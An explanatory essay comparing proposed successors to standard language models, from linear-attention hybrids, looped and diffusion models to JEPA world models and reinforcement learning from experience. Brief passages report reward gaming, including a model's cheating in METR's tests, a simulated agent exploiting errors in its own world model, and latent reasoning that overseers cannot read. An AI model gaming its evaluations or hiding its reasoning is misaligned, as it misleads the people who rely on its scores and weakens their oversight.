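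The same operation can follow the ball under the cups if the memory is larger. When the address k_t is (1, -1)/√2 and b_t is 1, the expression in brackets becomes a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps two columns of the memory as a hand swaps two cups. Without the factor of 2, every entry of the matrix is 1/2, so the layer averages the two columns and loses the ball's position.

In practice the swaps are slightly imperfect because a_t and b_t never quite reach 1. A multiplier of -0.999 still gives the correct sign after 10,000 ones, but the number has shrunk to about 0.00005.

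The main drawback of a fixed-size memory is poor recall. In Olmo Hybrid, one Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 MiB of memory however long the text is. Merrill and colleagues put an ordinary attention layer at 512 MiB for 32,000 tokens, or 128 MiB with a common memory-saving technique. The Gated DeltaNet layer uses less memory because it doesn't keep everything. Each head (one of 30 parallel memories in a layer) uses addresses of 96 numbers, and at most 96 such addresses can be at right angles to one another. Once a head has stored more than 96 items, some addresses overlap, and reading one item brings back traces of others. This makes it difficult to copy a page word for word. The layer also discards information before the user asks a question, so it may already have lost a telephone number from page 3 of a contract when someone asks for it on page 90.

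For this reason Olmo Hybrid keeps attention in every fourth layer. A model might need both kinds of layer to read code, for example. If a program swaps its variables many times and then uses one to look up an entry in a long list, the model has to track the swaps and recall the list.

Many developers now build hybrids, but this supports the critics less than it seems to. According to Merrill and colleagues, the linear layers in Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 omit the factor of 2, so they cannot perform the sign flip. Lower memory use is enough reason to adopt hybrids.

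### Looped models and latent reasoning

A looped model passes its data through the same layers several times, which adds the depth that Anil finds lacking but no extra parameters. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) defines the basic version, in which the network turns the text into vectors, applies a transformer block to all of them, feeds the output back into the same block, and reads off an answer after a chosen number of rounds. In Coconut, a related method, the model works through a sequence of steps as in chain of thought, but at each step it feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of converting it into a word. Overseers cannot read either kind of latent reasoning as text.

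Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this type in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Two layers encode the input, four form the loop, and two more turn the result into a prediction. The loop starts with random numbers and receives the encoded input again on every pass, so later passes can still use the original question. The team varied the number of passes at random during training, which lets users choose the number when they run the model. With 32 passes, the data go through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, though the model stores only eight.

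The Ouro models, which ByteDance and academic researchers released later in 2025, run their whole stack of layers up to four times. After each pass, a small extra component estimates whether to stop, so easy tokens can take fewer passes than hard ones. This addresses the complaint that a standard transformer spends the same number of steps on both.

Loops have the largest advantage on problems with many independent parts. To add up 1,024 numbers, a model that writes out one addition at a time needs 1,023 steps. A looped model could add neighbouring pairs simultaneously, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Xu and Sato derive the general form of this comparison, assuming a network large enough to do all the work of a round at once. The advantage disappears if every step depends on the one before, as when each of 1,000 clues leads to the next.

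Four passes through a looped model's stack take about four times as much arithmetic as one. The basic version also recomputes every position each time, whereas a model that writes tokens can reuse stored results for the earlier ones. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time may still be similar, since writing tokens one by one leaves much of a chip idle. Training is harder too, and Geiping's team sent corrections back through only the last eight passes to limit memory use. Because the passes share their weights, looping lets a model compute for longer but doesn't give it more room to store facts. It also doesn't address Tworek's main complaint, since the weights stay frozen however many passes the model makes.

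### Text diffusion

An ordinary language model writes from left to right and cannot change a token after writing it. A text diffusion model starts with a whole passage of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Shen Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such model, LLaDA. For each training example, the software picks a random fraction between 0 and 1, hides roughly that share of the tokens and trains the network to restore them from the words on both sides. The loss counts only the hidden tokens.

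To answer a question, LLaDA starts with the question followed by, say, 100 blanks. The network predicts all 100 tokens at once. It keeps the few most probable predictions, turns the rest back into blanks and predicts those again with the kept tokens as additional context. If it keeps ten more tokens on each pass, it finishes in ten passes, where a left-to-right model would need 100. It can also choose the end of a passage before the middle, which should help when the ending limits what can come earlier, as in a rhyme or a crossword.

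Tokens chosen in the same round can clash because each is chosen without regard to the others. Suppose two blanks could equally well contain "New York" or "Los Angeles". The network gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 1/2 each for the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 1/2 each for the second. If the software chooses the two words independently, it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Filling one blank per round solves this problem but loses most of the speed. LLaDA's basic procedure also doesn't revise words that it has already kept, although some later designs do.

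The model also cannot simply store its results for the beginning of the answer and reuse them, because every word can depend on the words after it. LLaDA2.0, a 100-billion-parameter successor from late 2025, works around this by filling in one block of text at a time, from left to right. Other developers, including Inception Labs with Mercury and Google DeepMind with Gemini Diffusion, have mainly pursued speed.

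Text diffusion barely changes the network. LLaDA is a transformer without the causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones, so any improvement would be evidence for a different objective and way of generating text. But each round of generation runs all the layers again over the whole answer, which provides some of the extra depth that Anil wants.

### Explicit symbols and program search

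None of these networks contains explicit rules that apply to any value of a variable, and Gary Marcus wants to add them. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he describes a small network trained to copy binary numbers but shown only even ones, which all end in 0. Given the odd number 1111, it answers 1110, because the correct last digit was always 0 during training. The one-line program "output = input" never makes this mistake. Today's models are vastly larger and train on far more varied data, so they copy numbers easily. Marcus is concerned that they still fail in this way whenever a problem differs enough from their training data, and he recommends neurosymbolic systems, which pair a network with a program or solver.

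François Chollet reaches a similar conclusion by considering how to learn from few examples. He designed ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. One way to solve them is program search, in which a computer tries combinations of basic operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape, until it finds a program that turns every example input into the right output. Three examples may be enough, and running the program on the new grid then gives an exact answer.

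100 operations can be combined into 10 billion different five-step programs. If a neural network narrows the choice to the five most promising operations at each step, only 3,125 programs remain. Chollet thinks human reasoning works somewhat like this, with intuition guiding an explicit search. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to build systems that work this way.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) shows how the halves can work together. A symbolic engine applies its rules to the statement of a geometry problem and deduces everything that follows. If it can't reach the desired conclusion, a language model proposes an extra point or line and the engine tries again. The two alternate until they find a proof or run out of time. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. Bad suggestions from the language model couldn't cause a false proof, because the engine accepted only valid deductions.

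Most subjects, however, lack the exact language that geometry has. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Transformer notes that the rules left out any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words. A modern system can use a network for recognition, but someone must still choose the symbols that connect it to the rules. Those symbols are the sort of built-in human knowledge that Sutton warns against in "The Bitter Lesson".

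Many language models now write a program, run it and read the result, and people disagree about whether this already makes them neurosymbolic. Marcus says it does, and in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) he argued that companies had improved their models by adding the symbolic tools he had recommended for years. He has a point by the ordinary definition, because the interpreter that runs the program has variables, follows exact rules and is not a neural network.

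Defenders of language models can reply that a mathematician who uses a calculator is still doing the mathematics. The network determines when to write code, what the code should do and whether to use the output, and it learned all this from text and rewards, with no symbolic machinery inside it. In December 2024, Chollet speculated that o3 works by searching through possible chains of thought, a kind of program search in which the programs are written in ordinary language. If he is right, a model might be doing part of what he recommends even without a code interpreter.

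If we accept Marcus's label, his criticism no longer gives a reason to expect today's leading systems to stall, because they already include the missing ingredient. It is more useful to ask how much these systems lose without their tools, and the answer varies by task. In 2024 Google DeepMind needed AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, and a newer version of AlphaGeometry to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary prose. But a language model still does better multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by writing a line of code than by working through about a million single-digit multiplications in words.

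## The case for predicting the world instead of words

Yann LeCun agrees with Chollet that an intelligent machine has to search for its answers. But LeCun wants it to search through predicted states of the world rather than programs or strings of words, and to learn how the world behaves mainly from video and other sensor data. He set out this plan in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), while he was at Meta. He left in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which raised $1.03 billion before it had a product or research results of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*.

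LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they are getting really good at writing code, but that this won't lead to human-level intelligence. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his complaint that companies are building AI agents even though almost none of these agents can predict what their actions will do.

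### What a child learns without reading

At a conference in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). People rarely write down what everyone already knows, such as that a cup pushed off a table falls or that a toy behind the sofa still exists. In LeCun and Manyika's interview *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun gives the example of eight-month-old babies learning about gravity by throwing one toy after another from their highchairs and watching them fall. Once the babies have learned that objects fall, a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't.

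However, the babies in this example also act and see what happens, which they couldn't do by watching a video. LeCun's plan therefore needs records of actions as well as video.

He also thinks developers can't close the gap by teaching more answers. They pay experts to answer common questions and train the model on the results, but there are always more unusual questions, and a model that seemed brilliant can fail on a slightly different version of a basic one. Tworek makes a similar complaint about reinforcement learning. LeCun thinks models fail this way because they have no underlying picture of the situation from which to work out a new answer.

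LeCun admits that the success of text prediction surprised him. He had spent at least ten years trying to get the same result from video. He hoped that by predicting what happens next, a system would learn that space has three dimensions and that objects move independently. Video turned out to be much harder to predict than text.

### The trouble with pixels

LeCun points out that nobody can assign a probability to every possible video frame, as a language model does for every token in its vocabulary. Even a frame of 64 by 64 pixels in 256 shades of grey has 256^4096 possible versions, a number with nearly 10,000 digits.

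A network that outputs a single frame must instead blend the possible outcomes. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, so a certain pixel will be either 0 (black) or 1 (white). Guessing 0 or 1 gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing 0.5 gives 0.25. Training to minimise this error therefore teaches the network to predict grey, and the ball appears as a faint smear in both places.

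The number of possible frames does not by itself prevent a model from predicting them. There are also far too many possible 4,096-token texts to list, but a language model avoids listing them by predicting one token at a time. Image generators can likewise predict a picture one small patch at a time. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps, produce sharp results without calculating a probability for every possible picture.

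LeCun's argument about waste is stronger. If a network has to predict every pixel in a video of a car passing a tree on a windy day, its error depends on the position of every leaf. The network then uses capacity on details that nobody could predict and few people would need. LeCun compares this with the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the positions and speeds of its molecules.

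### How JEPA works

JEPA, LeCun's alternative, compares summaries instead of pixels. To train a JEPA on photographs, engineers hide part of each picture, and the system then goes through four steps.

1. An encoder turns the visible part, x, into a summary s_x, which is a list of numbers.
2. A second encoder turns the hidden part, y, into a summary s_y.
3. A predictor takes s_x and the location of the hidden part, and outputs a guess p at the missing summary.
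4. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and the real summary, ‖p − s_y‖².

With video, x can be the first few seconds and y the seconds that follow. The system doesn't have to turn p back into a picture, so training can lower the loss either by improving the predictor or by removing from the summaries whatever it can't predict. The summaries lose the leaves but keep the car, because its path is predictable.

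In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), Mahmoud Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, compared a network trained to predict summaries with a similar one trained to predict pixels. They froze both networks and fitted a simple classifier to each one's outputs, using 1% of the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The classifier was right about 67% of the time with the first network and about 41% with the second. This is good evidence that predicting summaries helps a network learn to recognise objects more efficiently than predicting pixels does, but the experiment didn't test planning or an understanding of physics.

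The method also works with words. VL-JEPA, which LeCun and several future AMI Labs engineers published in December 2025, predicts a summary of the answer to a question about an image. "The cat is asleep" and "the cat is sleeping" have nearly the same summary, so the wording in the training data hardly affects the loss. LeMagIT reports that the 1.6-billion-parameter model did about as well at visual understanding as the best 2-billion-parameter models and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations to produce text.

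### Collapse and its remedies

The easiest summary to predict is one that never changes. If both encoders output a row of zeros for every picture, the predictor can do the same, and the loss is zero even though the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. In partial collapse, the encoder outputs, say, 1,000 identical numbers, so the summary varies from picture to picture but holds no more information than a single number.

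Contrastive methods prevent collapse by adding mismatched pairs, such as the visible part of one photograph and the hidden part of another, and training the network to give the two parts dissimilar summaries. LeCun objected in 2022 that long summaries may need an enormous number of such pairs. VICReg, a method he developed with Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce, doesn't need mismatched pairs. It penalises any number in the summary that varies too little across a batch of pictures, which rules out the row of zeros. It also penalises any two numbers that rise and fall together, which rules out the copies.

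Assran's team used a less direct method, in which gradient descent trains only the first encoder and the predictor. The second encoder is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the first, so training can't directly adjust it to make its summaries easier to predict. A constant output would still give a loss of zero. Training usually avoids that outcome, but researchers can only partly explain why.

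Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a simpler remedy in *LeJEPA* (2025). They argue that summaries should form a round, bell-shaped cloud, spread equally in every direction, and they prove that under certain assumptions this shape gives the lowest error when nobody knows what later tasks the summaries will serve. Their loss is

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × departure from the bell shape

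where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. To measure the departure, the software picks a random direction, records how far each picture's summary lies along it, and compares these distances with a standard bell curve. It then repeats this for many directions. Of 1,000 pictures, about 683 should lie within one unit of the centre, whereas a collapsed encoder puts all 1,000 at the same point and incurs a large penalty. In their main ImageNet test, a simple classifier on top of the frozen network reached about 79%, roughly what Assran's team had achieved with an encoder of the same size. LeJEPA's advantage is that it makes training simpler and needs no slowly updated copy.

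None of these remedies ensures that the summary contains the right information. Vlad Sobal and colleagues, again including LeCun, showed this in 2022 using videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. JEPA-style models learned to represent the dot when the noise changed in every frame, but when the noise stayed the same throughout each video, they represented the noise instead. Fixed noise is perfectly predictable and differs from one video to the next, so encoding it satisfies both the prediction loss and the penalties against collapse. LeJEPA's bell-curve test doesn't obviously rule this out either. A self-driving car could have a similar problem, because a parked van is easier to predict than a child about to run into the road.

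### Planning in imagination

LeCun's main reason for wanting a world model is that a machine can use one to plan. For this, the predictor needs the action as an extra input:

s_(t+1) = P(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the summary of the situation at time t, a_t is an action the machine might take, and P is the predictor. Applying P repeatedly to its own output predicts the result of a sequence of actions.

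Suppose a robot has to push a cup to a spot 10 cm to the right and 5 cm forward, and the summary consists only of the cup's position. (Real summaries contain hundreds or thousands of numbers that lack such simple meanings.) The robot's software encodes a picture of the goal as (10, 5) and then tries three sequences of pushes in the model. Their predicted end positions are (9, 5), (10, 0) and (4, 4), which are 1, 5 and about 6.1 cm from the goal. The software keeps the first sequence, tries small variations on it, and keeps the best of those. The robot makes only the first push, then looks at the cup again and makes a new plan, so a small error in the model doesn't ruin the attempt.

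Gaoyue Zhou and colleagues, including LeCun, built such a system in *DINO-WM* (2024). They used an encoder that others had trained and kept it frozen, which also rules out collapse. They trained only the predictor, using recordings of actions and their results. Given a picture of the goal, the system could find its way through simulated mazes and push objects into position. Meta's V-JEPA 2 later used much the same method to control real robot arms.

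LeCun concedes to Manyika that LLMs also search when they write many candidate answers and pick the best one, but he calls this a very primitive form of search. Searching through summaries has an advantage because they consist of continuous numbers. The software can calculate how a slightly harder push would change the predicted distance to the goal and adjust the push, which it couldn't do with words because they can't be changed by small amounts.

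This kind of planning has weaknesses. A position just behind a wall may look close to the goal even though every route there is long. The search also tends to find plans that rely on errors in the model. Fortune (2026) traces many current world models to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose program learned to dodge fireballs inside its own simulation of a video game. In some runs, it found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but this didn't work in the real game. Making the simulation more random reduced the problem.

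That result also bears on LeCun's safety claim, quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, that once such systems have goals, "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". Ha and Schmidhuber's program pursued exactly the goal they had set, but in a world that existed only in the model.

For longer plans, LeCun proposes a hierarchy of models. The lower levels predict detailed events over short periods, and the higher levels leave out more detail and predict further ahead. A person planning a journey, for example, decides to take the train before thinking about which foot to put on the step. LeCun leaves open how a machine would decide which level to use.

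### World models that generate pictures

AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The term already covered very different products. World Labs, founded by Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, builds models that produce pixels, an approach LeCun wants to avoid.

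World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that takes text, images, video and 3D data, and generates new views of a scene from any camera position. Each input image has a place in 3D space, which helps the model keep the scene consistent as the camera moves. In one demonstration, Atlas produced an aerial view from a single photograph of a garden. The garden was accurate, but the model invented everything else. When it was given a second photograph, it also got the neighbouring cottage right, and a third photograph let it do the same for the main house. Invented buildings might be acceptable in a film, but a robot using the model would need a way to tell which parts of the scene were guesses.

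By LeCun's definition, this is only part of a world model. Moving a camera is an action, but it changes only the view, so the task doesn't require the model to predict what happens when someone pushes a chair. Radiance Fields' *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* reports that human raters preferred Atlas's camera-controlled videos to one rival's 75% of the time and to another's 94%. It also notes that World Labs published no paper or code with the announcement. World Labs released the model on 12 November 2026, while AMD, the chip maker, was buying the company for $8.2 billion.

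Google DeepMind's Genie models come closer to LeCun's definition because users can act inside the worlds they generate. The first version (2024) learned from videos of people playing 2D games, with no record of which buttons they pressed. One part of the system compared each frame with the next and chose one of eight codes. Another part had to reconstruct the next frame using only the earlier frames and that code. The code therefore had to contain the information that couldn't be predicted from the earlier frames, which was mostly the player's actions. Users could later enter the codes as controls. This partly solves the shortage of action data that LeCun's approach also faces. Genie 3 (2025) generates 3D worlds that users can explore in real time.

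Some companies also use generative models to control machines. In *Runway*, an essay about the video company he helps run, Germanidis argues that robot data is scarce and video practically unlimited, so Runway trains a model on video before adapting it to a particular robot. Inc. Russia reports another company's claim that robot arms controlled with its model, Odyssey-3, recovered from failed grasps even though the training data contained no such failures. Both accounts rely on the companies' descriptions of their own products, but they suggest that a model that generates pixels can still be useful for controlling machines.

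### A different objective, usually the same network

World Labs calls Atlas a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer", and most JEPA encoders are transformers too. LeCun could therefore be right about objectives, data and search even if Anil is wrong about depth, or vice versa.

LeCun's critics reply that a network trained to generate every detail can also form abstractions, because abstractions help it predict. In 2023, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on flat pictures with no information about distance. They could tell from the network's internal numbers which parts of a scene were near and which were far, even at early steps when the picture still looked like noise. Changing those numbers changed the layout of the finished picture. On this evidence, LeCun's objection to generative training mainly concerns efficiency.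 Predicting pixels doesn't prevent a network from forming abstractions, but Assran's experiment suggests it is a slow way to learn them.

LLMs can also answer some questions about cause and effect. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 identified the cause correctly in 97% of pairs such as altitude and temperature. Much of this could be recall, since you can read in many books that it gets colder as you climb. Zhijing Jin and colleagues prevented such recall in a study that year by asking models which causal claims followed from a list of correlations between unnamed variables, and the models did little better than chance. Both studies predate models trained to reason at length, so they are poor evidence about current systems.

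More recent evidence comes from software, where models now complete some tasks that take people 16 hours. Such a model can presumably predict some of the effects of its changes to a program. But a coding agent can also run the program, read the error message and try again, so it can succeed with fairly poor predictions. A robot carrying a tray of glasses can't recover from a mistake this way. LeCun's criticism of agents is therefore most persuasive for actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

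LeCun's own approach has produced much less so far. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's choice of target but found that current models remain brittle. In September 2026, Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reported that AMI Labs co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and that he gave no product plans or release date. No product seems to have followed since. The lack of a product is a weak argument against the idea, because LeBrun had warned investors from the start that the company would begin with fundamental research. LeCun told his audience at Brown that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

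## The case for learning from the system's own experience

LeCun's systems would still learn mostly from recordings. David Silver and Richard Sutton instead want a system to produce its own training data by acting and seeing what happens. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning.

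In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably won't make it better than people at many of the most important ones. They say that developers have used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will. A system also can't learn an undiscovered theorem or technology from existing text.

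They also wrote that progress from human data was "demonstrably slowing". That fits OpenAI's slow progress on prediction at the time, but not its faster progress since February 2026. A model trained on human data can also become slightly better than the people who produced it, because imitation can cancel out errors they don't share, though not errors they all make. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so a model that picks the most popular move avoids many of their mistakes. When the games came from players rated up to 1,500, the model didn't outplay them.

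### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning treats the system as an agent in a loop with its environment. At time t the agent is in a state s_t and takes an action a_t. The environment returns a reward r_(t+1), which is a single number, and a new state s_(t+1). The agent's objective is to make the discounted sum of future rewards as large as possible on average:

G_t = r_(t+1) + γ r_(t+2) + γ² r_(t+3) + ...

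The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a health assistant can recommend a lazy weekend, with a reward of 1 now and nothing later, or a hard exercise routine, with rewards of −1 now, 0 next month and 3 the month after. With γ = 0.9, the routine is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 3 = 1.43, which is more than the weekend's 1. With γ = 0.5, the routine is worth −0.25, so the weekend is the better choice.

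An agent that had to wait for the end of a long sequence would learn slowly. Many methods therefore also learn a value V(s), which estimates the discounted sum from state s onwards. Temporal difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, corrects each estimate using the next one:

V(s_t) ← V(s_t) + α [r_(t+1) + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)]

Here α is a small step size. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.6 and, one move later, at 0.4. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, it lowers the earlier estimate to 0.58 before the game ends.

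When an agent learns from its own experience, its actions affect what it sees next, so a stronger agent reaches new situations and can keep learning from them. In pretraining, by contrast, a language model's guess has no effect on what it reads next.

### Streams, actions, rewards and reasoning

Silver and Sutton want an agent to keep acting and learning in one continuous stream for months or years, whereas a language model usually carries little from one conversation to the next. The health assistant they propose would follow a user's sleep and activity, see what its advice led to, and adjust. It could also act through the programs people use, and a scientific agent could operate a telescope or a laboratory robot. Agents built on language models already run code and operate computers, so the plan for agents to act through software is well under way.

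Silver and Sutton also prefer rewards that measure the consequences of an answer. Developers often ask a person to judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, and if that person undervalues a good strategy, the model learns to avoid it. Similarly, a report from someone who has eaten a cake is better evidence of whether it tastes good than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

They also doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for reasoning and warn that a system that imitates human thought inherits human mistakes. A model trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms and would have needed experiments to go beyond them. They concede that systems that reason in less human ways may be harder to interpret.

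### What AlphaZero was given

AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind stopped using human games, first in AlphaGo Zero and then in AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The programmers gave AlphaZero the rules, a network suited to board positions and a search procedure, but no opening moves or piece values.

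For each position, the network outputs a probability p(a) for every legal move a, and a value v, its forecast of the result. The search uses both to explore possible continuations, 800 times per move during training, and produces improved move probabilities π(a). When the game ends, z records the result as 1, 0 or −1. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

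The second term has the same form as a language model's loss, but the target comes from the program's own search instead of human text. Looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network produces without search, so training the network to match the search results usually improves its play.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. The full training run took nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. AlphaZero later won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. AlphaGo Zero provides a more direct test of the value of human data. DeepMind also trained a version of its network on expert games. That version predicted human moves better, but the self-taught version was beating it within a day.

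However, systems that learned from experience also had weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by using tactics that KataGo had rarely met in self-play. Critics say language models fail in a similar way when they are asked unusual questions.

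### Why Go is a favourable case

Go has exact rules and takes little computing power to simulate, and every game has a clear result. Silver and Sutton admit that agents trained this way "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems in the real world.

Fast simulation matters a great deal, because if each of AlphaZero's 44 million games had taken a day, playing them one after another would have taken about 120,000 years. Silver and Sutton accept that physical trials take time, and suggest that this could slow AI self-improvement to a safer pace. As a remedy, they propose that the agent learn a model of the world and use it to plan. Silver's team built such a system, MuZero (2019), which learned for itself how moves affected the game and used this to plan. But MuZero still practised on an enormous number of simulated games, so it is weak evidence that an agent could learn from a few real trials.

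Most work also provides no automatic signal of how well it was done. *Echo* (2026), a paper on learning from users' corrections, points out that when an agent drafts a proposal, nothing in its digital workspace automatically shows whether the proposal is any good. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes a partial solution, in which language agents learn from the states that follow their own actions, without outside reward. This can teach an agent what its actions do, but not how much people value the results.

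Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of usable signals, such as costs, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. A second network could combine these into a reward that suits the user's goal, and feedback on the user's satisfaction would correct that network over time. For someone learning Spanish, the reward might start as exam results. The agent could then raise the learner's marks by drilling past papers, and the learner might not notice until they struggled to speak Spanish in Madrid. Even exact automatic scoring can be gamed, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests showed. Silver and Sutton think repeated corrections can often fix a bad reward, but they don't claim that success is guaranteed.

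### Starting from nothing

A player who makes random moves still wins about half of its games against an equally bad opponent, so AlphaZero could learn from wins and losses from the start. Random attempts at programming would succeed far less often. An agent typing letters and spaces at random would produce a given 20-character line about once in 4 × 10^28 attempts. A language model, however, can write a plausible program before it has received any reward.

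DeepMind used human data in several harder cases. AlphaStar, which reached the top level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, first learned to imitate human players from recorded games, even though StarCraft has exact rules and a clear winner. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. AlphaProof supports their view that experience can supply far more data than people do, but it also suggests that starting from human data helps.

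In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton says that prior knowledge can help, and Javed, his former student, accepts as much pretraining as anyone wants. They object that learning stops after pretraining.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed hold that the world is always far more complex than any agent in it, a view they call the big world hypothesis. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex agents can't fully model each other. Every agent's model of the world is therefore a rough approximation, and an agent does better if it keeps adapting to the part of the world it is in.

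For example, suppose an agent can store only a straight line but must predict the curve y = x² as x goes from 0 to 10. The best single line is wrong by up to 12.5. If the agent fits a new line for each stretch of length one, its error never exceeds 0.125. A bigger model could store the whole curve, but *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes a setting in which the agent remains limited at any size because it is part of the environment.

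The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't establish how accurate a model must be or how often it needs to change. Yearly retraining might be enough for an assistant that answers tax law questions, but a robot whose motors are wearing out would need to adapt much sooner.

Sutton also calls synthetic data, which laboratories generate to supplement human text, "a big mistake". The program that produces it is tiny compared with the world, and people have to decide which data are good. Javed gives the example of a drone that flies by echolocation. Experts would have to work out what its synthetic data should look like, but the drone could learn from its own flights. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving companies train mainly in simulation, he replied that teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulators. He wants agents to learn their own simulators and correct them.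 He thereby concedes that human-built simulation can work where a company can pay for it. If language models take over more of the engineering, simulators for other tasks will also become cheaper to build.

### Where Sutton parts from LeCun and the large laboratories

LeCun and Sutton both want machines that learn a world model and plan with it. LeCun expects most of the learning to come from prediction, and in 2016 he compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. Sutton thinks reward gives the whole system its purpose.

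They also differ on how a system should form abstractions. JEPA's summaries leave out what the system can't predict. In *The Oak Architecture*, a 2025 talk, Sutton proposes building abstractions around things the agent can learn to bring about. For example, a robot might construct the feature "the door is open" and set itself the task of making it true. It would then learn a behaviour that opens doors and a model of that behaviour's results, so it could plan with "open the door" as a single step.

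MuZero and LeCun's DINO-WM both learn a model and then plan with it, contrary to Sutton's statement to Sequoia Capital that AI has no examples of this. Javed makes a narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself. His claim is harder to refute because it depends on what counts as an abstraction.

The dispute with laboratories that add reinforcement learning to pretrained models seemed smaller in 2025. Silver and Sutton treated DeepSeek's reasoning model as an early sign of the change they wanted, and thought existing technology was a good enough foundation if researchers chose the right algorithms. By July 2026 Sutton was calling deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and saying they needed "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. A month earlier, he had argued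 that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output. A language model with a proof checker can test its own proofs, though Sutton could answer that people built the checker.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, promises a "superlearner" that will discover everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. The announcement says "No pre-training. No imitation", so the objection about starting from nothing applies in full. It also describes "a world built to teach it". Simple early lessons in that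 world could solve the problem of rare rewards, but someone would have to design them, and Javed wants to end that dependence on human designers.

Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026. They want an agent with a trillion parameters that learns continuously on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed admits that just storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts today. Sutton assumes that hardware performance will double every 18 months, which would bring only a tenfold gain in five years but a hundredfold gain in ten. On that assumption, 2,000 watts would be enough for now.

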